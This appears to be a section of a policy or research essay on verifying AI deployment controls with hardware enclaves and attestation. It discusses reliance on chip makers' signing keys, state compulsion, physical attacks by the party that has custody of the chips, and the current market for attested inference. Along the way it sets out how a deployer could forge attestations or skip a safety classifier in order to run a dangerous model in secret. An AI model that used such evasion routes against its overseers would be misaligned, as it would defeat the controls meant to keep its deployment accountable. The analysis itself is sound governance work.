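Gloria Z observes that anyone who has access to a chip's signing key, or can certify one, can in principle produce a valid report for any measurement without having the chip. Those who can certify keys don't need to break anything to do this. In the example service, the certificates lead back to Intel or AMD for the CPUs and to NVIDIA for the GPUs. Duddu and colleagues openly accept this reliance on the manufacturer in KNOX, where verifiers trust any attestation signed with the manufacturer's secret key.

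*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* suggests that a government could defeat the scheme by compelling a chip maker to hand over keys and a cloud provider to hand over traffic. Its author concedes that the part about chip makers is speculative, since it assumes they keep copies of the keys. Still, all three makers are American, so another country would have reason to worry. Gloria Z thinks a treaty probably could not rely only on makers based in one of the countries it binds.

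Outside review can reduce the risk of mistakes. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) reports a review of the TDX firmware, done for Google in collaboration with Intel. Such a review gives little evidence about how Intel generates and stores its keys. Open chip designs, such as the OpenTitan project, would let outsiders inspect more of the hardware, and keys derived from random physical variations in each chip would reduce the need to trust the factory. The processors that serve large models today offer neither.

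### Who has custody of the chips

Defenders of enclaves argue that physical attacks are cheap only for someone who can reach the server. At large cloud providers, that means getting past armed guards, biometric locks and cameras, and involving several people who might later talk. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google. She calls removing the host from the trust boundary a bad threat model, and sees the purpose of the technology as making compelled disclosure "technically too expensive". A cloud provider that attacked its own customers would risk a business worth billions if any employee involved talked.

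Critics reply that this gives up the main promise of enclaves. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, argues that physical access is the very threat enclaves are supposed to protect against. De Meulemeester and colleagues list people who could get such access, including data-centre staff, anyone who handles the hardware in transit, and governments with the power to compel it. In a treaty, the inspected party owns the building and the chips, so Gloria Z counts physical attacks, side channels and collusion with chip makers as in scope. Ansari similarly judges that none of twenty governance mechanisms is adequate against a state-level deployer.

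Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different operators. If the company behind the example service rents servers from a cloud provider with no stake in evading the controls, the two businesses would have to conspire to carry out an attack, so the quote is good evidence. If the company owns the data centre, the party under suspicion controls the guards and cameras, and a signed statement that the company controls the processors only confirms the problem. The remaining barriers are a few hundred dollars of equipment, some skill, and the fear of exposure. These may well deter a firm from skipping a classifier to save money, but they would not deter a state that wanted to use a dangerous model in secret.

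### Attested inference in late 2026

Customers can already buy attested inference, mostly as a privacy product:

| Provider | Availability |
|---|---|
| Apple, Google, Meta | built into consumer services |
| Cohere | on sale to businesses |
| Phala, NEAR AI, Venice, Tinfoil | on sale, with enclaves as a main selling point |
| OpenAI | pilot with a small group of business customers |
| Anthropic | published design |

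*Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that Cohere plans to release its full serving software as open source so that auditors can confirm it doesn't log or leak data. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive announced the company's private inference pilot on 25 November.

The market for enclave-based inference is still small. Miller estimates that enclave-based providers handle at most 0.5% of the roughly 25 trillion tokens that pass through OpenRouter each day. He also reports that OpenRouter disconnected three providers in November after a researcher planted fake secrets in prompts and watched for anyone who used them. One of the three was apparently Phala, which runs only enclave-based inference. The disconnection does not establish where the secrets leaked, and a prompt can pass through ordinary servers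 before it reaches an enclave.

Attestation alone is not enough for a buyer who wants evidence of deployment controls. The buyer also needs to know whether the measured code includes the classifier and the policy, whether anyone outside the company has read that code, and who can approve its replacement.
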